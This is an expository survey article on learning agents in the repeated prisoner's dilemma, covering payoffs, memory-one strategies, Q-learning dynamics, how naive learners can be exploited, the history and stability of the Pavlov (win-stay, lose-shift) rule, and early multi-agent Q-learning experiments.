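# Exploitation of learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: defection, extortion and Pavlov play

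## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the learners that play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. Economists use it to model how firms keep prices high without an agreement, and biologists use it to model how cooperation evolves.

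Classical game theory models the players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma as reasoning their way to a best strategy. Many papers instead model them as learners, which adjust their play to the payoffs they receive. Two learners may end up in mutual defection or stable cooperation, and a player who understands how a learner works may steer it into an unequal bargain. The outcome depends heavily on the kind of learner.

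### Payoffs

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets a payoff of T and the cooperator gets S. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. The numbers below are the ones Press and Dyson (2012) call conventional in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
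|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | R, R = 3, 3 | S, T = 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | T, S = 5, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

Two inequalities define the dilemma. The first, T > R > P > S, makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The second, 2R > T + S, makes mutual cooperation the best joint result. Without this second inequality, two players could do at least as well by taking turns defecting. With the conventional payoffs, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

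In a single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating; against a defector, 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Players also defect in every round of a repeated game if they know how many rounds there are. Both defect in the last round because no later round depends on it. Their choices in the second-to-last round can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

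Backward induction fails when the players cannot tell which round is the last. The usual model multiplies a payoff by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. γ can also be read as the chance that another round follows. A payoff of x in every round is then worth x/(1 − γ) in total. Suppose the other player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Cooperating is worth R/(1 − γ), and defecting is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). With the conventional payoffs and γ = 0.9, these come to 30 and 14. The two are equal at γ = (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 for the conventional payoffs, and cooperation is better when γ is higher.

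This is one case of the folk theorem. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that, with a long enough horizon, a Nash equilibrium can support nearly any payoff that each player would accept over acting alone. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players reach. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every γ, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with an opponent who always defects. The existence of cooperative equilibria is therefore weak evidence about which outcome two learners will reach, and one has to examine how they learn.

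### Strategies with one round of memory

Most of the results concern memory-one strategies, which set the probability of cooperating based only on the two moves of the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, written CC, CD, DC and DD with the player's own move first. CD means "I cooperated and the other defected", and the other player records the same round as DC. A memory-one strategy is therefore a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome.

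| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move and by convention opens with cooperation. Pavlov cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones, so two Pavlov players can return to cooperation after a slip. Grim trigger defects forever once the other player has defected. It needs to remember only the previous round, because its own defection in that round shows that it has already been triggered. If each of the four probabilities of cooperating is zero or one, there are sixteen possible strategies. The probabilities can also be fractions, as in (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), a version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three.

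Press and Dyson proved that if one player remembers only the last round, any strategy the other player uses, however long its memory, yields exactly the same scores as some memory-one strategy would. Limiting the other player to one round of memory therefore does not restrict the scores it can get. The result does not cover two learners playing each other, because a learner that keeps adjusting is influenced by its whole history, not only the last round.

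### Q-learning

In many of these studies, the learner uses Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It needs no description of the game or model of the other player. In the version with one round of memory, the state is the last pair of moves, so there are four states. The algorithm keeps a number called a Q-value for each of the two actions in each state, eight in total. For example, Q(CC, D) estimates the total discounted payoff from defecting after a round of mutual cooperation and then always choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

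Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner looks up the current state s.
2. It usually plays its greedy action, the one with the higher Q-value in that state. At a rate set by the parameter ε it explores, which means departing from the greedy action.
3. It receives a payoff r, and the two moves just made become the new state s′.
4. It corrects the single Q-value it has just tried out:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

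The term max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of the two Q-values in the new state, which is the learner's current estimate of what the rest of the game is worth. The term in brackets is the difference between the new and old estimates of the move's value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference that the update adds to the old estimate. The other seven Q-values do not change.

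Papers define ε differently. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the probability of playing the non-greedy action. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) uses it for the probability of choosing an action at random, which selects the greedy action half the time. With an ε of 0.1, a learner therefore plays the non-greedy action in 10% of rounds in the first paper and 5% in the second.

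In this example of one update, the payoffs are conventional, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the learner's experience consists of mutual defection. In every state, defecting has the Q-value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Cooperating has the Q-value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it earns the bottom payoff for one round before defection resumes. After DD, the learner explores by cooperating, and the other player happens to cooperate too. The payoff is 3 and the new state is CC, where the higher Q-value is 10, so the new estimate of the value of cooperating after DD is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. This is 3 more than the old value of 9, and Q(DD, C) rises by a tenth of the difference, to 9.3.

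That is still below 10, so the greedy action after DD remains defection. If the other Q-values stayed fixed, it would take four such coincidences in a row to make cooperation the greedy action. Each exploratory cooperation that meets a defector pulls the estimate back toward 9, and this happens nine times out of ten if the other player cooperates in only one round in ten. Starting values therefore matter, because a learner that begins with a high enough Q-value for cooperating will try it without needing such a coincidence first.

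### Why a second learner breaks the guarantee

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the Q-values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 under four conditions. Payoffs must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. Its learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is still infinite (a rate of 1/(n + 1) on the nth trial of an action is sufficient). The environment must also be a fixed Markov process, in which the probabilities of each payoff and each next state depend only on the present state and action and never change.

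An opponent with a fixed memory-one strategy satisfies the last condition. Its chance of cooperating depends only on the previous pair of moves, so the learner can treat it as a fixed part of the environment. Given enough exploration and suitable learning rates, the learner will find a best reply.

An opponent that learns does not satisfy this condition. While the opponent plays grim trigger, the correct value of cooperating after CC is 30, at γ = 0.9. If the opponent then learns to always defect, the correct value of the same move in the same state falls to 9. The state looks the same, so the learner can detect the change only by receiving lower payoffs. The shrinking learning rates that the proof requires make the problem worse, because old experience becomes ever harder to overwrite. Many studies therefore keep α constant and give up the theorem's guarantee.

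The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that algorithms that treat other agents as if they were not learning may never converge, but often do well enough in practice. Meylahn and Schäfer find that two Q-learners with constant learning and exploration rates keep moving from one pair of strategies to another, so they measure the fraction of time the learners spend in each pair.

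If the players take turns learning, each faces a fixed environment while it learns. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) let one player learn a best reply while the other keeps its strategy fixed, then swap the roles repeatedly. They solved for the eight Q-values under each of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies to find which are best replies to themselves. Except at a few borderline combinations of payoffs and γ, three are: always defect at any γ, grim trigger when γ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), and Pavlov when γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P).

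Tit-for-tat is ruled out because a player who has just defected alone does better by abandoning it. If both players keep to tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting forever, which at γ = 0.9 is worth about 23.7 to the original defector from that point. Cooperating in every round from then on is worth 27.

In the most widely used version of the game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Pavlov is not a resting point for these learners. The threshold in the Pavlov condition is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed. Reducing T from 5 to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/2, so whether Q-learners can settle on Pavlov depends on the payoffs.

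### Three kinds of learner

Learning algorithms for this game differ in what they attach a value to.

The simplest learner has no states. It keeps one value for cooperating and one for defecting, and updates them by the rule above with the state left out. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call such Q-learning misspecified in a game, because its estimates depend only on the learner's own action while its payoffs depend on both players' actions. Such a learner cannot represent a rule like "defect if the other just defected". Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that when two such learners keep exploring at a small constant rate, only mutual defection is stable in the long run, although reaching it can take an extremely long time when γ is high.

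Standard no-regret learners also judge single actions. Their average payoff approaches that of the best single action against the moves the opponent actually made. This comparison assumes the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did, so defection always scores highest. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two such learners settle at 0.2 a round each, while two tit-for-tat players would earn 0.6. The paper proposes comparing whole strategies instead, allowing for how the opponent would respond to each.

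The eight-number Q-learner described earlier assigns a value to each action in each state. Since the next state includes its own move, it can learn that defecting now leads to a state in which the other player defects. Studies define the state differently. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that early work often used only the learner's own previous move, which is too little to support reciprocity.

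The remaining kind of learner adjusts its whole strategy by long-run payoff instead of valuing separate moves. It shifts its probabilities of cooperating slightly to raise its average payoff against the other player's present strategy. Wolfe and Plotkin work out when this leads toward cooperation in a simplified game, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. Let r be the other player's reciprocity, which is its probability of cooperating after the learner cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the learner defects. Each extra unit of cooperation loses the learner c and gains it br, so the learner moves toward cooperation when r is above c/b and toward defection when r is below it. Always defect and always cooperate both have r = 0, so the learner moves toward defection against either.

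All three are naive learners in their usual form: each improves its own payoff without modelling how the other player reacts or learns.

### What it means to exploit each one

Exploiting a learner means using the way it learns to gain at its expense. If the learner assigns values to single actions, the exploiter manipulates its record of past payoffs. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes how the exploiter's moves change the learner's accumulated experience, which in turn changes its later responses.

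Suppose a learner always plays its greedy action, with α = 0.1, γ = 0 and the conventional payoffs, and starts out valuing cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1. An exploiter who always defects gets 5 a round for eleven rounds, until the value of cooperating falls below 1 and the learner starts defecting. A more patient exploiter cooperates in a little over a third of the rounds, just often enough to keep that value above 1, and averages more than 4 a round indefinitely. The learner averages barely more than it would get from mutual defection.

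The scheme works only if the learner never explores, since even a few trials of defection would show that defecting has a higher payoff. No-regret learners are safe from it in the long run. Defecting yields at least 1 more than cooperating in every round, so if a learner's average regret goes to zero, the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates must also go to zero. This protects the learner from exploitation but also prevents it from sustaining cooperation.

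Against the other two kinds, the exploiter can use a different method: it commits to a fixed strategy and lets the learner find its best reply. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, each player gets 0.5 a round when both cooperate. Suppose the exploiter cooperates with probability 0.6 after the learner cooperates and never after the learner defects. Its reciprocity of 0.6 is above c/b = 0.5, so a learner that adjusts its play to raise its long-run payoff moves toward always cooperating. Once the learner always cooperates, the exploiter gets 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 a round and the learner gets 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

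A Q-learner with states learns the same reply if it is patient enough. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 0.5 now and raises it by 0.6 a round later, so it gains from cooperating only when its discount factor γ is above 5/6. An impatient Q-learner would defect and leave both players with nothing. Press and Dyson's extortion strategies rest on the same principle, since each time the learner improves its own score, it also raises the exploiter's score.

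## 1965 to 1993: Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift rule

The Pavlov rule is more than twenty years older than Q-learning, and for most of that time it had a poor reputation. A player using it repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and switches after a bad one (P or S). Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah identified the rule in 1965 and called it "simpleton". David and Vivian Kraines named it Pavlov in a 1989 paper, but they too thought the older label "well deserved", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

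The Kraineses preferred slower versions of the rule. In their family of strategies, n-Pavlov, a player keeps a running probability of cooperating and adjusts it in steps of 1/n. R and T make the move just played more likely, while P and S make it less likely. The adjustment is one step for R and P and two steps for T and S. With n = 4, a player who was certain to cooperate and met a defector drops to a probability of 1/2. With n = 1, a single step covers the whole range from 0 to 1, which gives win-stay, lose-shift. (The encyclopedia's formula raises the probability of cooperating after T and lowers it after P. This must be a slip, because with n = 1 it would produce tit-for-tat.)

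They recommended n = 3 or 4. Larger values do slightly better against players who cooperate at a fixed rate of at least one half, but the number of rounds needed to settle into cooperation with a responsive partner grows exponentially with n. Two tit-for-tat players need no such training, so the case for Pavlov depends on how well it handles mistakes. In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, Kraines and Kraines (1993) point out that tit-for-tat does poorly against a copy of itself when players sometimes make the wrong move.

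### Recovering from a mistake

In the table below, the first player in each pair defects by mistake in round 2, and both players follow their rules from then on. The payoffs are the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Round | Two Pavlov players | Payoffs | Two tit-for-tat players | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 (mistake) | D, C | 5, 0 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | C, D | 0, 5 |
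| 4 | C, C | 3, 3 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, D | 0, 5 |

In the Pavlov pair, the player who defected by mistake earns 5 and so defects again. The partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 in round 3, both switch, and cooperation resumes in round 4. Over rounds 2 and 3, the player who made the mistake earns 6, the same as they would have earned from two rounds of mutual cooperation, and the partner earns 1.

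After the single defection, the two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 a round until another mistake happens. That mistake may restore cooperation, but it may just as easily start a run of mutual defection.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated the long-run average payoffs when each player has a small probability e of making a mistake in every round. Two tit-for-tat players average (T + R + P + S)/4, which is 2.25, however rare the mistakes are. Two Pavlov players average about 3 − 5e, or 2.95 if one move in a hundred is a mistake.

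Pavlov also exploits players who always cooperate. After one mistaken defection against such a player, it earns 5, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation at once. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators therefore do about as well as the others and can become common by chance. Defectors can then invade by exploiting them. Because Pavlov exploits them, unconditional cooperators do badly in a Pavlov population and stay rare.

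The recovery works only if the players move at the same time. If they take turns and each applies the Pavlov rule to the last two moves, then after one mistaken defection the sequence defect, defect, cooperate repeats, and they cooperate on only one move in three. In the payoff table for the alternating game in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pavlov earns 106.5 against itself, close to tit-for-tat's 104.5. Forgiver, a more forgiving strategy, earns 174.8 against itself.

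### Nowak and Sigmund's simulations

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund changed the rule's reputation, but their first simulations, published in 1992, left it out because they covered only strategies that respond to the other player's last move. Pavlov also responds to its own last move. Most runs ended in permanent defection. But if one of the starting strategies was very close to tit-for-tat, reciprocators eventually drove out the defectors, and then a more generous version of tit-for-tat replaced the original.

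For their 1993 paper in *Nature*, they allowed memory-one strategies in general, but excluded probabilities of exactly zero or one. Every player therefore departed from its usual move now and then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the design:

1. Everyone in the starting population cooperates with probability 0.5 after every outcome.
2. In each generation, a strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how its score compares with the population average.
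3. Every 100 generations, a small group with a new, randomly chosen strategy enters the population.
4. The run continues for 10 million generations, long enough to try about 100,000 new strategies.

Steady mutual cooperation emerged in 90% of the runs. Strategies close to Pavlov dominated 91.7% of those cooperative populations, or about 82.5% of all runs. Tit-for-tat and its generous version together accounted for less than 8.3% of the cooperative populations.

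Sigmund (1998) explains in *The Social Life of Automata* that Pavlov seems to have no chance of invading a population of defectors, because it cooperates with them every second round. A retaliating strategy such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger has to displace the defectors first. Pavlov can then replace the retaliators because it handles mistakes better.

This result depends on players making mistakes. Bruce Linster ran evolutionary simulations in 1992 and 1994 with 26 simple strategies that never erred, and no strategy dominated the way Pavlov had. Grim trigger usually made up more than half of the surviving population, while Pavlov survived in smaller numbers. Grim trigger does badly when players make mistakes, because a single mistake between two grim trigger players sets off a long run of mutual defection.

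Pavlov's success also depends on its opponents. Kraines and Kraines (1995), in *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, studied populations made up only of Pavlov-type players and found that the immediate version, win-stay, lose-shift, often fared poorly. Players who learned much faster than the rest overreacted and could not invade. In a tournament, each strategy meets every entrant, however weak. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran one with 204 strategies and the conventional payoffs. Pavlov came 88th with 2.616 points a turn, and tit-for-tat came 69th with 2.638. The 1993 simulations are good evidence that Pavlov can spread and last in a population prone to mistakes, but they do not show that it is the best strategy in general.

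### When Pavlov is an equilibrium

Suppose two Pavlov players have just cooperated, and one of them considers defecting once before going back to the rule. The defection earns T. In the next round both players defect and earn P, and after that both cooperate again. Keeping to the rule would have earned R in both rounds. The two paths are identical from the third round on, so the defection does not pay if

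R + γR ≥ T + γP, which means γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The same comparison applies after mutual defection, when both players again cooperate under the rule. After a round of different moves, both defect. Cooperating instead would earn S rather than P and delay the return to cooperation by a round, so a player never gains by doing so. The inequality therefore determines whether Pavlov is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by departing from the rule after any sequence of moves, including mistakes. Usui and Ueda's condition for Q-learners has the same threshold, and Bertrand and colleagues add that exploration must be rare enough.

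With the conventional payoffs, the threshold is 1. Defecting once earns 5 + γ over the two rounds and cooperating earns 3 + 3γ, so defecting earns 2(1 − γ) more, which is positive for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9 the gain is small, 5.9 against 5.7, but it rules out Pavlov as an equilibrium. If T is 4 instead of 5, the same defection earns only 4.9, and Pavlov is an equilibrium.

Claims that Pavlov is stable must therefore specify the payoffs. Imhof and colleagues mention that some call the rule "perfect tit-for-tat" because it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for typical payoffs. Sigmund calls a Pavlov population stable on the condition that 2R exceeds T + P. Some γ below 1 can satisfy the inequality above only if this condition holds. The most familiar payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, fail it because both sides equal 6.

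Even where the condition holds, an equilibrium strategy may not last in an evolving population. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) explain that for every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, some sequence of mutants can destabilise it. A mutant that behaves exactly like the residents can spread by chance and allow a second mutant to succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Mistakes make this harder because they reveal differences between strategies that otherwise behave alike. Imhof and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that Pavlov is evolutionarily stable among strategies of finite complexity when players make errors, while tit-for-tat is not.

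### Pavlov against a player who always defects

Against an opponent that always defects, Pavlov alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1. It averages (S + P)/2 = 0.5 a round, half of what it would earn by always defecting. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3. Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round against the same opponent and 1 in every later round.

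The defector's average of 3 equals what each player earns from mutual cooperation. Over a long game without discounting, a player facing Pavlov therefore does equally well by defecting forever or cooperating forever. Defection lowers the pair's combined payoff from 6 a round to 3.5, and Pavlov bears the whole loss. Discounting makes permanent defection against Pavlov better than permanent cooperation, because the 5 comes before the 1. At γ = 0.9, defection is worth about 31.05 in total and cooperation is worth 30.

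Mistakes also break the tie in defectors' favor. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, a defector gets 2.985 a round against Pavlov by the formulas of Imhof and colleagues, while two Pavlov players get 2.95 each. Defectors also do better against one another than Pavlov does against them. With these payoffs, defectors therefore outscore Pavlov players however few defectors there are, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that overturning a Pavlov population takes an invasion of more than 10% defectors. With T = 4 and no mistakes, a defector averages only 2.5 against Pavlov, and Pavlov players outscore defectors as long as they are the majority.

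*Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata* reports that always defect can invade Pavlov but cannot invade a slightly random variant of it. Suppose the variant cooperates after mutual defection with probability 0.9 instead of 1. It then cooperates with a defector in about 47% of rounds, and the defector averages 2.89. Two players using the variant still recover from mistakes, so they average more than 2.89 with each other if mistakes are rare enough. The winning populations in the 1993 simulations were only close to Pavlov, so they may have included variants of this kind.

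Pavlov's success also depends on how large the benefit of cooperation, b, is relative to its cost, c. Imhof and colleagues used the simplified game to calculate which strategy would prevail in a large population with rare mutations and occasional mistakes. When the only strategies are Pavlov and always defect, Pavlov can win only if b is more than three times c. Adding tit-for-tat and always cooperate lowers that threshold to twice c.

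The difference comes from how Pavlov becomes common. In a population split evenly between Pavlov and defectors, Pavlov scores higher only if b > 3c. If tit-for-tat displaces the defectors first, Pavlov only has to resist them once it is common, and b > 2c is enough. With c = 1 and 10,000 individuals, always defect made up 97.4% of the long-run distribution at b = 1.5, and Pavlov made up 96.5% at b = 2.5. Tit-for-tat stayed below 2%, although Pavlov needed it to succeed at the lower threshold.

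### A fixed rule and a learned strategy

Sigmund calls win-stay, lose-shift arguably the simplest learning rule, since a player using it responds to its latest payoff. But its four probabilities of cooperating never change, so it does not learn in the sense that matters for the rest of the subject. After a million rounds against a defector, it still cooperates every second round. The slower n-Pavlov strategies carry information forward from earlier rounds in their running probability of cooperating. In the evolutionary simulations, each player's strategy is fixed, and only the mix of strategies in the population changes.

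A Q-learner can also learn to play Pavlov, as Bertrand and colleagues proved for suitable starting values, but its Q-values can still change afterwards. If a permanent defector replaced its partner, a Q-learner that kept exploring would learn that cooperating after mutual defection earns 0 while defecting earns 1, and it would stop cooperating. The steady average of 0.5 is therefore a weakness of the fixed rule, and a learner that had reached Pavlov would get it only until its Q-values adjusted. The condition on γ matters for both the fixed rule and the learner, because a learner that defects once against a Pavlov partner can find out whether defecting increases its return.

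## 1996 to 2010: Q-learners that often end in mutual defection

The 1993 evolutionary simulations selected among players with complete strategies, whereas a Q-learner has to find its strategy while it plays, possibly against another learner. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how well Q-learners do this. Most earlier work on reinforcement learning had dealt with single learners, teams with a shared goal, or zero-sum games, none of which describes the prisoner's dilemma.

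### Sandholm and Crites's experiments

In some experiments the Q-learners played against tit-for-tat, and all of them learned to play optimally. With the conventional payoffs and a discount factor γ above 2/3, the optimal reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every round. At γ = 0.9, this earns a discounted total of 30, compared with 26.3 for alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit-for-tat never changes its rule, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence guarantee can hold for a learner that remembers the last round.

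In other experiments the opponent was another Q-learner, and all the learners had difficulties. Each one's adaptation kept changing the other's environment, and neither started with any knowledge of the game or any policy that encouraged cooperation. Sandholm and Crites varied the learners in three ways:

- **Length of history.** A learner can take the last several rounds as its state. Crandall and Goodrich, who later adopted this design, usually used one round. The number of Q-values grows quickly with the length of the history, from 8 for one round to 32 for two and 128 for three.
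- **Type of memory.** Some learners kept their Q-values in a lookup table. Others used a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own earlier activity back in as input and can in theory retain information from any point in the past.
- **Exploration schedule.** Some learners went on exploring for longer than others.

Learners with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011) report in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the lookup tables were also faster. The tables probably did better than networks partly because updating a table changes a single Q-value, while updating a network's weights changes its estimates for many histories at once.

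Later authors often cite Sandholm and Crites for the claim that simple learners converge to defection. Their work supports that claim well for learners without memory, which always learned to defect, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006). The support is much weaker for learners with memory. Sandholm and Crites found that cooperation was hard for these learners and that some designs managed it better than others, but not that all of them defected. Even the designs that did best may not have cooperated reliably.

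### How learning leads to defection

If the other player cooperates with probability p, then under the conventional payoffs defecting earns 1 + 4p on average and cooperating earns 3p, which is 1 + p less. A learner without memory has only one state, so its two Q-values include the same estimate of future payoffs, which cancels out when it compares them. If it samples both actions against the same mix of moves, its Q-value for defecting ends up higher, whatever p is. The same applies to the other learner.

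A learner with memory could discover that cooperating now brings cooperation later, but only if its current opponent reciprocates. Let r again be the other player's reciprocity, the increase in its probability of cooperating when the learner cooperates instead of defecting. Cooperating lowers the learner's current payoff by between 1 and 2. If the other player then cooperates instead of defecting, the learner gains 3 if it cooperates in that round and 4 if it defects, so its expected later gain is between 3γr and 4γr. At γ = 0.9, cooperating cannot raise the learner's expected discounted payoff unless r is at least 0.28, and it always does so once r is above 0.74.

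Two learners that begin by moving at random have r = 0, so each learns that defecting yields a higher payoff in every state. Once both defect regularly, neither responds to the other's occasional cooperation, and r stays near zero. A learner with memory can represent reciprocity, but it learns to reciprocate only if the other player already does.

The argument about learners without memory compares 1 + 4p with 3p and assumes that p is the same in both. Two learners that adapt to each other can violate that assumption for a long time, because a Q-learner updates only the action it has just played. Its Q-value for the other action may therefore date from a time when the opponent behaved differently.

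### When learners without memory cooperate

In earlier experiments by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners that chose output levels in a model of competing firms learned to cooperate at least partly. Their paper starts from an argument that seems to rule out cooperation between Q-learners. Once both learners have settled down, each faces a fixed environment, in which Q-learning finds a best reply. The result must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, and for learners without memory the only one is mutual defection.

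To find out how this could happen, they analysed a simplified case in which α = 1, γ = 0 and exploration is very rare. Each action's Q-value is then the payoff the learner got the last time it played that action. Suppose two such learners are cooperating, and each has a Q-value of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

1. Player 2 explores by defecting. It gets 5 and player 1 gets 0.
2. Player 1 now values cooperating at 0, and player 2 values defecting at 5. Both defect and get 1.
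3. Player 2 has lowered its value for defecting to 1 but still values cooperating at 3. It cooperates and gets 0, while player 1 gets 5.
4. Both now value cooperating at 0, so both defect, and they keep defecting.

A single exploratory defection is enough to end cooperation. To restore it, both players must explore by cooperating in the same round, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0. If each ε-greedy learner chooses at random in 1% of rounds, cooperation breaks down about once in 100 rounds and returns about once in 40,000. The imbalance grows as ε shrinks. Waltman and Kaymak proved that such learners converge to mutual defection whatever the payoffs.

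The result changes under Boltzmann exploration, in which a learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The parameter τ, called the temperature, controls how much it explores. The larger the gap between the two Q-values, the less often the learner tries the worse action. Leaving mutual cooperation takes one player overcoming a gap of R − P, while leaving mutual defection takes two players each overcoming a gap of P − S. As τ approaches zero, the learners converge to mutual cooperation if

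R − P > 2(P − S)

and to mutual defection if the inequality is reversed. With the conventional payoffs, both sides equal 2. In this borderline case the learners spend a third of their time in mutual cooperation and the rest in mutual defection, because either player can end cooperation but only both together can restore it.

Waltman and Kaymak then ran simulations in which exploration started high and gradually decreased. Each game lasted 500,000 rounds, and they ran 50 games for each combination of settings. The table gives the number of games in which both players cooperated in the final round.

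| T, R, P, S | R − P and 2(P − S) | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 | Boltzmann, α = 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 | ε-greedy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 8 and 2 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 2, 0 | 7 and 4 | 1 | 49 | 13 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | 4 and 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 3, 0 | 3 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results for α = 1 fit the theory closely. Waltman and Kaymak also call the theory quite robust to lower learning rates, which seems generous. In the first row, ε-greedy learners with α = 0.05 cooperated in 48 of 50 games, although under the theorem for α = 1 they should always defect. At that learning rate, one round of being exploited lowers a Q-value of 9 only to 8.55, so cooperation can survive a single defection. Boltzmann learners, by contrast, cooperated less at low learning rates. Many applications are likely to use low rates to allow enough experimentation, as Dolgopolov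 points out in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Vassiliades and colleagues found that payoffs similarly influenced Q-learners that remember the last round and use Boltzmann exploration. Their game had payoffs of 5, 4, −2 and −3. In some runs, the learners instead used internal rewards of 3.81, 1.76, −44.82 and −46.32, which an evolutionary search had selected for producing cooperation. The game was still a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection was now almost as bad as being exploited and far worse than mutual cooperation. The new rewards made cooperation more common, as did a high learning rate combined with a low discount factor. Waltman and Kaymak's theorem does not cover learners with memory, but these rewards satisfy its inequality by a wide margin.

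### Learners that cycle instead of settling

Researchers also studied the opposite extreme, in which the learning rate is close to zero and play changes smoothly. *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning* describes earlier work that linked Boltzmann learners of this kind to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory. Under these dynamics, an action becomes more common in proportion to how well it performs compared with the others. Defection always performs better in the prisoner's dilemma, so it takes over. ε-greedy learners follow different dynamics because they switch abruptly to the other action when its Q-value becomes the higher one.

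*Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) describes how ε-greedy learners without memory behave in all two-player, two-action games. In its prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, some starting values lead to permanent mutual defection, while others lead to a cycle of four phases that never exactly repeats.

The cycle begins with both players cooperating. Each occasionally explores by defecting, which earns 4 and slowly raises its Q-value for defecting. Eventually one player's Q-value for defecting overtakes its Q-value for cooperating, and that player starts to defect regularly. The other player's Q-values then fall until neither action is clearly better. Play then alternates between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection, and the first player keeps the advantage. When the exploited player's Q-values have fallen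 far enough, it starts defecting too, which lowers the first player's Q-values. Both then go back to cooperating.

They return to cooperation because their Q-values are still above the payoff from mutual defection. In the plotted example, the Q-values are a little over 2 at that point, while mutual defection gives about 1. When both players defect, their Q-values for defecting soon fall below those for cooperating, which have barely changed. Mutual cooperation then gives 3, which raises the Q-values for cooperating and keeps both players cooperating for a while.

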